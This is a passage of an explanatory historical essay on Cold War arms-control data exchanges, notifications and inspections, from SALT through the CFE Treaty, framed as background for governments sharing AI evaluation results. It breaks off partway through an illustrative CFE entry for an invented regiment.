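# Military Data Exchanges and Notifications, from SALT to New START, and What They Imply for Sharing AI Evaluations

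## What military data exchanges are and what problem they address

In a military data exchange, states give each other figures on their armed forces at scheduled times and in an agreed format. From the 1970s to the 2020s, the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and most of the states of Europe took part in such exchanges. They told each other how many missiles, tanks or aircraft they had and where they kept them. Between scheduled exchanges they sent notifications, each reporting a single event, such as the movement of a missile or a large military exercise, before or soon after it happened. Some, but not all, of the agreements behind these exchanges also capped the weapons that the figures described.

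Armies normally keep this kind of information secret because an adversary could use a list of bases to choose targets. Governments began sharing it because secrecy also had drawbacks, which theorists of international politics explain through the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard statement of the problem, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A state that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, and those countries have to plan for that whatever the builder intends. Before the First World War, British ministers objected that Germany's new fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks they were partly right but overlooked Germany's defensive reason to build, since its colonies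 and trade were already vulnerable to the larger British fleet.

Two states may both arm even if neither wants a war. Jervis describes this as a game in which each of two players can either hold back on arms or build them. In the version called the Stag Hunt, both players rank mutual restraint first, being armed against an unarmed rival second, mutual arming third, and being the unarmed one last. A player who doubts the other's restraint will still arm to avoid the worst outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players instead rank being armed against an unarmed rival first and mutual restraint second, and if they meet only once, arming is the only rational choice. Real officials have reasoned in much this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which considered what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if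 both did. The memorandum favoured building and left out the case in which neither built.

Jervis then lists conditions that make restraint more likely, including a stronger expectation that the other side will hold back and less harm from being cheated if it does not. Information about a rival's forces affects both. Figures that show no build-up strengthen the expectation, and early news of a build-up gives a state time to respond, so it can wait instead of arming on suspicion. But information does not change what a government wants. If a rival would prefer to be armed while its neighbour is not, an accurate count of its tanks only confirms the neighbour's fear.

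### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. This expected Soviet lead was called the "missile gap". Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the American intelligence estimates in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In December 1957 analysts thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which Stoertz says was still somewhat high.

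The missile gap in fact favoured the United States. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on combat duty in January 1960 and had deployed only two by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first American ICBM, the Atlas D, had become operational in September 1959.

The figure of 500 began as a projection of Soviet bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. At a Moscow air display in 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. From that assumption and the factory's floor space, it projected some 500 bombers by the early 1960s. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs and worked out that the factory was producing the planes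 in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. This discredited the bomber projection, but by Kaplan's account Air Force Intelligence kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

When evidence about Soviet forces was scarce, estimates tended to follow the interests of whoever made them. In one 1960 estimate, the Air Force, whose budget grew with the Soviet threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. The CIA's figure was in between. All of these figures were based on a few flight tests and rough guesses about factory capacity, and all were too high. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, recalled in WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had not understood during the 1960 election campaign that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates.

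Soviet claims also misled American analysts. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted that mass production had begun. His announcement was a declaration of forces in a way, but it followed no agreed format and required no reply, and Americans could not inspect the forces it described.

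The analysts could not easily correct the mistake because they reasoned, as Stoertz records, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove a lack of deployment. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, went further, giving briefings about missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Refuting them required showing that no missiles were hidden anywhere in the largest country in the world. The U-2 spy plane could not show this because it photographed the test ranges but left most of the possible deployment areas uncovered, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy for diplomatic reasons. The Corona satellites provided the missing evidence. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, and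 by the late summer of 1961 most of the suspected missile sites had turned out not to be missile sites.

Meanwhile, early in 1961, the new US president, John F. Kennedy, tripled the construction rate of Polaris missile submarines and doubled production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, listed the resulting force as 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 submarines with 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers.

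A bad estimate does not explain all of this. In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon reproduces a conversation from December 1962, more than a year after the estimate had collapsed, in which McNamara advised Kennedy to take the military's requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". McNamara explained the reasoning in his 1967 speech. Planners had to assume a "worst plausible case" about intentions as well as capabilities. He conceded that the Soviet arsenal of 1961 had been very small, but Washington could not be certain that it would stay small. Satellites had by then supplied a good count of existing missiles, but they could not show the missiles Moscow might build by 1966, which were the ones an American missile ordered in 1962 would have to face.

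Analysts disagree about how much this sort of fear drove the Cold War arms competition. McNamara spoke of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's build-up, or even the prospect of one, triggers the other's. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) rejects the idea that American programmes drove Soviet ones. The study is partisan, since it defends US nuclear modernisation against that charge, but some of its evidence comes from people who had no side in the argument. The Pentagon's history of the competition found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no simple cycle. A 1995 study for the Defense Department concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, but that it built so many weapons more because its defence industry had to keep its production lines running. Krepon replies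 that the two sides always competed, even if they did not always move in lockstep.

This dispute matters for data exchange because better figures can only help with the part of a competition that comes from misjudging the other side. If the Soviet Union was building missiles to keep its factories busy, no amount of American data would have slowed production. The missile gap is strong evidence that misjudgement alarmed Washington and helped to speed up its programmes, but it isn't evidence about Moscow's motives. It also predates the period that Trachtenberg and colleagues examine, which begins in the late 1960s.

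### Four sources of knowledge

Spies aside, a state that wants to know about a rival's forces has four sources:

- National technical means: its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which need no help from the rival.
- Data exchange: the figures that the rival hands over on schedule.
- Notification: the rival's messages about single events.
- On-site inspection: visits by its own inspectors, who compare the declared figures with what is there.

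*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the two superpowers checked compliance with the first SALT agreement of 1972 using satellites and presumably spies. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and then under START and New START, the two sides also reported the number, types and locations of the weapons that each treaty covered. Each side checked the other's reports with satellites and inspectors.

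None of these sources is much use alone. A declaration that nobody can check is no more reliable than Khrushchev's boast. Without a declaration, inspectors have a whole country to search and nothing to compare their findings with. If a rival declares that a certain base holds forty tanks, a small team can count them, and a different total is evidence that the declaration is wrong. Notifications keep the figures usable between exchanges. Without them, every weapon that had moved since the last exchange would look like a discrepancy, and inspectors could not tell an ordinary transfer from a concealed one.

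Sensors cover the places that the declaration leaves out and help inspectors choose where to go. The declaration also makes sightings easier to interpret. In 1960, an unexplained missile shed in a satellite photograph left analysts arguing over what it meant. Under a treaty with a complete list of missile sites, a missile at an unlisted site is a violation, and one photograph may be enough to raise the issue. The rival could still hide weapons, but it would now have to keep all the undeclared ones out of sight for years.

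Baker gives the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of what happens when one of the parts is missing. The agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it originally designed its inspections around the facilities that states declared. It repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting. Governments then strengthened the system, which also draws on tips from national intelligence agencies about where to look. Baker counts no known major failures in the verification systems of INF, START and New START, but a successful deception would not appear in the record.

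All of this requires a state to expose itself. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in the journal *International Security*, makes the general point that a state that wants to show its motives are peaceful must often take steps that leave it more vulnerable if its rival's motives are bad. Figures detailed enough to prove compliance may also help an attacker, so negotiators had to settle, item by item, how much detail was enough.

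### Binding and non-binding agreements, with and without limits

The agreements differ in legal force. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), START and New START are treaties, which are legally binding on the states that ratify them. The Vienna Document, an agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), is only politically binding, which means governments have promised to follow it but have no legal obligation to do so. This makes it easier to revise, because members don't have to send changes through their parliaments. They have reissued the Vienna Document four times since 1990, as the OSCE's *Key documents* page records, and amended it several times after that.

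The agreements also differ in whether they limit weapons or forces. The CFE Treaty capped five categories of weapon, and its parties destroyed roughly 50,000 weapon systems in its early years. START limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's own rules, and New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Vienna Document consists of confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs), which make military activity more predictable without limiting the size of any state's army. In practice, the limits came in treaties and the pure disclosure came in a political document, though that pairing isn't necessary.

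Where there is a cap, the other side can compare the declared number with it. The cap also commits each side to a limit for next year, which partly addresses the problem McNamara had in 1962. Without a cap, a state can compare the declared number only with last year's figure or with what observers see on the ground, and it has no grounds for complaint if it learns that its neighbour has added a brigade.

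The table lists the main agreements. For START and New START it draws on Good Authority's *Good to Know*, an explainer by political scientists.

| Agreement | Dates | Parties | What they disclosed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Signed 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | No scheduled figures; each side counted with its own satellites | Expired 1977 |
| SALT II | Signed 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | Agreed totals for each category of long-range weapon | Never entered into force |
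| INF Treaty | Signed 1987 | United States, Soviet Union (later its successor states) | Numbers, types and locations of the missiles it banned | Ended 2019 |
| Vienna Document | Adopted 1990; reissued 1992, 1994, 1999, 2011 | All OSCE states | Annual information on forces; advance notice of major activities | Formally still in effect |
| CFE Treaty | Signed 1990; in force 1992 | 30 states: NATO members, former Warsaw Pact members and Soviet successor states | Numbers and locations of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | Russia withdrew in 2023; many other parties have suspended it |
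| START | Signed 1991; in force 1994 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) | Numbers, types and locations of long-range missiles, launchers and bombers | Expired 2009 |
| New START | Signed 2010; in force 2011 | United States, Russia | As under START, with up to 18 inspections a year for each side | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired 5 February 2026 |

Four of the seven agreements (the INF Treaty, the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty and START) date from between 1987 and 1991, when the Cold War was ending, so it is hard to tell what effect the data exchanges had. Good Authority credits START with the removal of roughly 80 per cent of the strategic nuclear weapons then in existence. The exchange of figures may have helped to make cuts on that scale possible, or Washington and Moscow may have stopped fearing each other for other reasons and exchanged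 figures because it had become safe to do so. Whether disclosure made the competition more stable, and under what conditions, also matters for the United States and China, which might tell each other the results of AI evaluations, the tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

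## From Soviet secrecy to the first exchanged figures, 1969 to 1988

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first attempt to cap long-range nuclear weapons, opened in Helsinki in November 1969. For two and a half years, American and Soviet delegations negotiated how many missiles each country could keep, using figures that came almost entirely from the American side.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the talks, said at a 1994 conference that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer a figure for Soviet forces, then accepted it or adjusted it slightly. The conference is transcribed in Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*.

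The bargaining over submarines illustrates this method. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, explains to a Soviet deputy minister how the Americans arrived at the proposed limit of 62 Soviet missile submarines. They thought that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern boats. Replacements for two older classes brought the total to 48, and letting the Soviet Union trade in its old SS-7 and SS-8 land-based missiles for new submarines brought it to 62. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had since handed Kissinger a paper that also listed 62 boats, with 950 launchers, and Kissinger assumed that it was based on the figures he had given Dobrynin. The Soviet side had in fact calculated the 48 differently. Kissinger rejected that calculation but said that it made no difference to the United States how the Soviet Union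 arrived at 62.

He was right about a ceiling. Two governments can agree on a maximum without agreeing on how many weapons exist today, as long as each can count the other's for itself, and by 1972 the United States could count Soviet submarines and missile silos well enough by satellite. The agreement of May 1972 contained no number for land-based missiles. It froze the launchers that each side had, and Washington relied on its own estimate of 1,618 Soviet launchers.

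### Secrecy inside the Soviet delegation

The best-known story about SALT I comes from *Cold Dawn*, John Newhouse's 1973 history of the talks. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer in the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and said the American had no reason to tell the Soviet civilians what he knew about Soviet weapons. Ogarkov said such information was strictly for the military.

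Newhouse was not a negotiator, and people who took part confirm the background to his story but not the scene itself. May (2020), in *At the Negotiating Table for SALT*, excerpts an interview with David Fischer, the junior secretary of the American delegation, who remembered the Soviets making an opposite request. They asked that American and Soviet officers not meet at social events unless diplomats were present, because the generals had more in common with each other than with their own civilians. The two accounts are consistent if Soviet officers knew things that Soviet diplomats did not, and Dobrynin says they did. In another part of the conference transcript, held by the National Security Archive, he recalls that the diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons. In his telegrams to Moscow he called one Soviet bomber by its Western codename, Backfire, because the Russian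 name was secret. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, whether the negotiators could visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing, but this was impossible.

Dobrynin admitted that he sometimes exaggerated, and he was telling these stories for laughs, but Kissinger's account of the submarine figures supports his main point. Dobrynin also said that because of the secrecy, he had no way to argue when a general told him that a certain missile could not be given up. Secrecy kept Soviet civilians, as well as Americans, out of nuclear policy. Any figures handed over in Helsinki would also have reached the Foreign Ministry, and the General Staff had its own reasons to prevent that.

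It also slowed the talks. Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, was unwilling to explore ideas in person with his American counterpart, so he named two subordinates to do so with Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary. In *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Garthoff suggests that the arrangement protected Semenov, since Moscow could disown whatever a subordinate had said. Fischer thought the Soviets spent the first year to eighteen months learning American nuclear doctrine more than negotiating. He concluded that both SALT agreements made the rivalry more predictable, although neither side gave up any weapon it had planned to deploy.

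### The SALT II data base

The second round began in Geneva in November 1972. Ralph Earle, who joined as a consultant and finished as chief American negotiator, describes it in ADST's *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (1998). At the formal meetings, the two sides read out prepared statements, often on different subjects. When the Americans tried asking questions afterwards, Viktor Karpov, the second-ranking Soviet delegate, asked Earle to stop because the questions made Semenov nervous. The Americans also proposed one panel to settle definitions and another for verification, but the Soviets would not take part in either.

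The decision to adopt equal limits made an agreed count necessary. SALT I had set unequal limits, but the USINFO chronology of arms agreements records that in November 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the same total for both countries. Under equal limits, each country's starting count determines whether it has to cut. The treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets the limit at 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981.

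When President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, their chief negotiators signed a memorandum giving agreed numbers for 1 November 1978. Each side also declared its numbers as of the day of signature. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces all of these documents. There were ten categories, several of which stood at zero for both countries. The others were:

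| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles (all of them fixed) | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – of which for missiles with several warheads | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Launchers of submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – of which for missiles with several warheads | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
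| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| – of which equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In total, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283. The Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 to meet the first limit and another 150 to meet the second, while the United States was 33 above the second. The figures also show that in seven and a half months the Soviet Union had put multiple-warhead missiles on 48 more launchers, 32 on land and 16 at sea, without changing its overall total.

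American intelligence learned little from the data, which did not cover where the missiles were, which types they were, or how many spares were in storage. Yet the Americans had spent years trying to get it. In *Endgame*, his 1979 history of SALT II, the journalist Strobe Talbott reports that Semenov told them they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. When Karpov signed for 1,398 land-based launchers, Moscow became answerable for a number of its own for the first time. Dobrynin's claim that the Russians never once named a figure is true only up to that point. The signature also settled what counted as a launcher, so if an American satellite later photographed a 1,399th, Soviet officials could not reply that Washington was using the wrong definition.

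The negotiators also valued the June figures because they were meant to be the first in a series. The treaty required the two sides to keep the data base up to date through the Standing Consultative Commission, which SALT I had set up to handle compliance. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on the treaty, and the updates never began.

In 1979 the Soviets still did not share data on their missiles' performance. A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its designers, and American listening stations recorded these signals to work out what the missile could do. Washington had wanted a ban on encrypting them. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complains in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the final rule was meaningless, because the Soviets promised not to encrypt data relevant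 to the treaty's provisions and then kept the matters he cared about out of those provisions. Rowny was hostile to the negotiations. Earle says that he opposed having a treaty at all and was reporting throughout to Senator Henry Jackson's office. But the weakness he described was real, because the country testing the missile would decide which signals the other side needed.

### Troop totals that nobody could reconcile

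Soldiers are harder to count than missile silos. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Vienna to discuss cutting their forces in central Europe. NATO called the talks Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says the Soviet delegation objected to the word "balanced" because it suggested that the Pact had more troops and should cut more. Moscow preferred the phrase "equal security", which it also used at SALT. Earle says nobody on the American side there ever found out what it meant.

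NATO wanted a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops on each side. In June 1976 the Pact produced its own total for the first time: 805,000 ground troops in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Two months later the CIA (1976) put the number at 950,000, against 790,000 for NATO in West Germany and the Low Countries. On the Pact's figure the two alliances were close to parity, and a common ceiling would have required the East to withdraw 105,000 men and the West 90,000. If the CIA was right, the East would have had to withdraw 250,000. The Pact accepted the idea of a common ceiling in 1978, and after that the main remaining dispute was over the difference of 145,000 men between the two estimates of its forces.

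The two sides argued about them for the rest of the talks. The gap had several possible causes. The Pact might have been lying, or it might have been using a narrower definition of a soldier. American estimates were also sensitive to definitions. In December 1973 the CIA (1973) noted that its totals for MBFR left out the Pact's internal security personnel. The same paper raised the figure for ground troops by 2,000 after a second look at units that belonged to national air defence, and revised the air force figures because the CIA was now counting people in rear services. NATO might also have been wrong about how full the Pact's units were. Analysts could identify a division from photographs and radio traffic, but they had to estimate how many men were in its barracks in peacetime. The CIA counted 58 Pact divisions in the area. If it had assumed 2,500 men too many for each, that alone would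 have accounted for the whole difference.

Because the figures gave only a total for each alliance, nobody could find out which of these explanations was correct. Had the Pact listed its divisions and regiments with the strength of each, NATO could have compared the list with its own and seen where the two differed, such as a regiment missing from one of them, a category of troops left out, or a division at half strength. NATO could then have asked about specific differences and eventually visited a barracks to check. Such a list would also have shown NATO which divisions were under strength, and the Pact refused to give that much detail.

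In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand that the two sides agree on figures in advance. It proposed a small first withdrawal of American and Soviet troops, with 30 inspections a year to check the troops that remained. The East rejected the inspections as excessive, and the talks closed in February 1989 without producing any withdrawals.

### Notice of exercises, from Helsinki to Stockholm

Governments made more progress when they asked for less. OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* traces today's confidence-building measures to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, at which 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. They promised each other 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. An exercise can hide preparations for an invasion, because both begin with large numbers of troops leaving barracks, and notice gives neighbours a chance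 to tell them apart. Notice also requires very little disclosure, since Western observers would have seen 25,000 troops moving anyway. No country's permitted strength depended on the figures it reported, so governments didn't have the incentive to misstate them that had hampered MBFR.

The promise was still weak because it was political rather than legal, covered only a 250-kilometre strip of Soviet territory along the European frontiers, and did not allow a state that doubted a notice to go and check. The measure was meant for moments like September 1981, when the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops while the Solidarity movement was challenging the government of neighbouring Poland. The Soviet Union gave notice of the exercise, but the United States complained that the notice left out required details.

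A new conference opened in Stockholm in 1984 to tighten the rules and agreed on a text in September 1986. States now had to give 42 days' notice of activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, thresholds that the Vienna Document later lowered. Each year they also had to exchange calendars of the exercises they planned for the following year. The rules covered the Soviet Union as far east as the Urals. The larger change was that a state that suspected a breach could ask to inspect, and the host could not refuse. Inspectors had to be on the ground within 36 hours, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

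For decades, Soviet governments had treated on-site inspection as espionage. But in August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, came to the Stockholm conference and said that Moscow would accept inspections. An American team carried out the first one a year later, observing a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

### The INF Treaty and the first regular notifications

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian account from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, describes it as the first treaty in this field to include both a full and detailed exchange of data and reliable checks on the weapons' destruction.

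Unlike in 1979, each government listed every base, depot and repair site that held the missiles in a memorandum attached to the treaty. For each site, it gave the map coordinates and the number of missiles and launchers, including those in storage. The two governments also exchanged site diagrams and photographs of the missiles. They had to update the figures every six months and notify each other of movements between updates.

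In July and August 1988, soon after the treaty came into force, inspectors carried out baseline inspections at the declared sites to check the opening figures before many missiles had been destroyed. The Americans visited more than a hundred sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Neither SALT II nor MBFR included this step. Once a baseline establishes the starting number, inspectors can account for each missile as it is moved, crushed or burned. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

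The two governments could be this open partly because they were about to destroy the missiles, after which a list of bases would be little use for targeting. Baker points out that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections for these missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where more was at stake, and that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The two sides did not exchange site-by-site data on long-range missiles until START.

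In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to carry these messages. The centers were linked by satellite and staffed day and night, and they opened the following spring, in time to carry the INF notifications. Unlike the existing leaders' hotline, which was for crises, the centers were for routine messages that duty officers could send and receive in a fixed format without needing a minister's decision.

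Under an agreement signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union also had to notify each other, through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each side would give at least 24 hours' notice, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead would come down. In 1971 they had promised notice only of missiles that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. In the first minutes, a test looks much like an attack on early-warning radar, so a duty officer who is expecting the test has less reason for alarm. The agreement set no limits on missiles or launches, and each side could see for itself whether the announced launches took place.

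### Why Moscow changed

In July 1988 the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in Warsaw to discuss publishing their forces' totals. The minutes (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, 1988) show the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov, arguing that the figures had to be true because "we can no longer hide anything". He said the other side already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, so Western intelligence would notice if the published number was too low, and on-site inspectors would expose one that was too high.

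This is good evidence that Western intelligence had made secrecy seem less worthwhile, because Yazov had no reason to flatter NATO in front of his allies. It is weaker as an explanation of the timing. American satellites could count Soviet silos in the 1960s, but Soviet negotiators still withheld those numbers throughout SALT I. Part of Yazov's argument also depended on inspectors, who could come only because Moscow had agreed two years earlier to admit them.

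Economic strain doesn't explain the timing of disclosure well either, since Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, but it does help explain what Moscow wanted from disclosure. Yazov told his colleagues that the Soviet Union kept 2 per cent of its population under arms while other countries managed with 1 per cent. Within months the government had announced a cut of 500,000 men, and the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* judged that the Pact published its figures in January 1989 partly to press NATO into matching cuts. A government that has decided to shrink its army also has less to lose by disclosing its size. Tsypkin's *Glasnost' and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* likewise treats military secrecy as part of a wider political and economic crisis.

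Gorbachev's arrival is the explanation that best fits the dates. He took office in March 1985, the Soviet delegation accepted inspections in Stockholm seventeen months later, and the INF Treaty followed in 1987. Before him, the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had controlled negotiating positions almost alone, which had left Dobrynin unable to answer a general. Gorbachev brought civilians into defence policy, and once they had the numbers, the military could no longer end an argument by withholding them. Economic problems probably gave him much of his motive, and satellites made the concession easier, but both had existed under Brezhnev, when the figures stayed secret.

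The change was still incomplete in 1988, when General Anatoly Gribkov reminded the ministers at the Warsaw meeting that they would publish only totals, without a breakdown by country or region. The figures published in January 1989 seem to have been honest by the Pact's own reckoning. Yazov had privately told his colleagues that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO, and the published lead was 28,780. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* that the alliance had been asking for such data for many years, but he rejected the Pact's conclusion that the two sides were roughly equal.

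The two alliances' totals, shown side by side in Air & Space Forces Magazine, differed widely. The Pact claimed 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, and it put NATO's tanks at 30,690, while NATO counted 16,424. Western sources also disagreed with each other. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* noted that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, had put NATO's tanks at 22,200. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, was already warning that arguments over how to count could slow the next round of talks. Either Western intelligence was less exact than Yazov supposed or the two alliances were counting different things, and neither alliance could tell which from the totals alone.

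## The CFE Treaty: declaring every tank between the Atlantic and the Urals

In March 1989 NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on what became the CFE Treaty. The negotiators limited the weapons that an invading army would need, whereas the MBFR talks had tried to limit soldiers. This time they also agreed on what counted as a tank, and they required each state to report how many tanks each of its regiments held and where.

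*Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) describes an annexed list of the models covered, which anyone could check to see whether a vehicle counted. The list included 24 types of tank, 49 of armoured personnel carrier and about 100 of artillery, defined as guns, mortars and rocket launchers with a calibre of at least 100 millimetres.

### Equal ceilings for unequal armies

Twenty-two states, all members of NATO or the Warsaw Pact, signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set the same ceilings for both groups in five categories of weapon, known as treaty-limited equipment. It also limited any single state to about a third of the two groups' combined ceiling, a rule aimed at the Soviet Union. The table shows the holdings that governments declared for November 1990 and corrected the following February.

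| Category | Ceiling for each group | Most that one state could hold | NATO's declared holdings | Eastern group's declared holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

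Both groups had the same ceilings, so the Eastern group, which started with more equipment, had to make larger cuts. It had to give up 37 per cent of its tanks, compared with 21 per cent for NATO. More than half of NATO's tank cuts fell on Germany, which had inherited the East German army's equipment. Under the limits for aircraft and helicopters, NATO could even have added more.

The treaty set different limits for different parts of the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each group could keep only 7,500 tanks in the central zone, which consisted of Germany and the Low Countries on one side and Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary on the other. This limit made it harder for either side to mass an army for a surprise attack. A separate limit applied to the northern and southern flanks, where Norway and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union. A group that wanted its full allowance of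 20,000 tanks had to keep 3,500 of them in storage.

### The December exchange

Every 15 December, each state had to give all the others a printed description of its forces as of the coming 1 January. The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out what the description had to contain.

The book began with the chain of command, from the highest headquarters down to each brigade or regiment, plus any battalion that reported directly to a higher level. For air forces, it went down to the wing or air regiment. Under the *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, each unit had a record number that stayed the same from year to year, and its entry named the two headquarters above it.

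National totals came next, by model and by zone. The longest part followed, listing each unit's peacetime location and holdings. States had to give coordinates accurate to the nearest ten seconds of latitude and longitude, close enough to identify a particular barracks. They also listed vehicles that looked like treaty-limited ones but were not, so that nobody would mistake them for undeclared weapons.

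Further lists covered depots, repair units, training schools, police-type forces, and equipment awaiting scrapping or export. States had to give only a total for weapons used solely in research. The book ended with a list of the sites open to inspection and the airports that served them. If an army removed all its treaty-limited equipment from a site but kept using the site, it stayed in the book for three more years so other states could watch for equipment moving back in.

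States also reported how much equipment had entered or left service, and how much had entered or left the treaty area, during the past year. A reader could therefore check the new total by adding the arrivals to last year's total and subtracting the departures.

Between the annual December exchanges, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change in its armed forces' structure. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more, the state had to report the new figure within five days. It could leave smaller changes until the next exchange.

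The unit-by-unit listing provided the detail that the MBFR talks had lacked. Under the CFE rules, a state that falsified its national total also had to falsify the entry for at least one unit at a listed location.

### Checking one entry

An entry for an invented Soviet regiment, using the treaty's main headings, might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 04172 |
| Unit | 300th Tank Regiment |
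| Two headquarters above it | 75th Tank Division; 9th Army |
| Peacetime location | Borovka, 53°12′40″N 27°05′10″E |
| Tanks | 94 T-72 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 45 BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles; 12 BTR-60 personnel carriers |
| Look-alikes | 6 MT-LB-AT ammunition carriers |
| Artillery | 18 2S1 howitzers, 122 mm |

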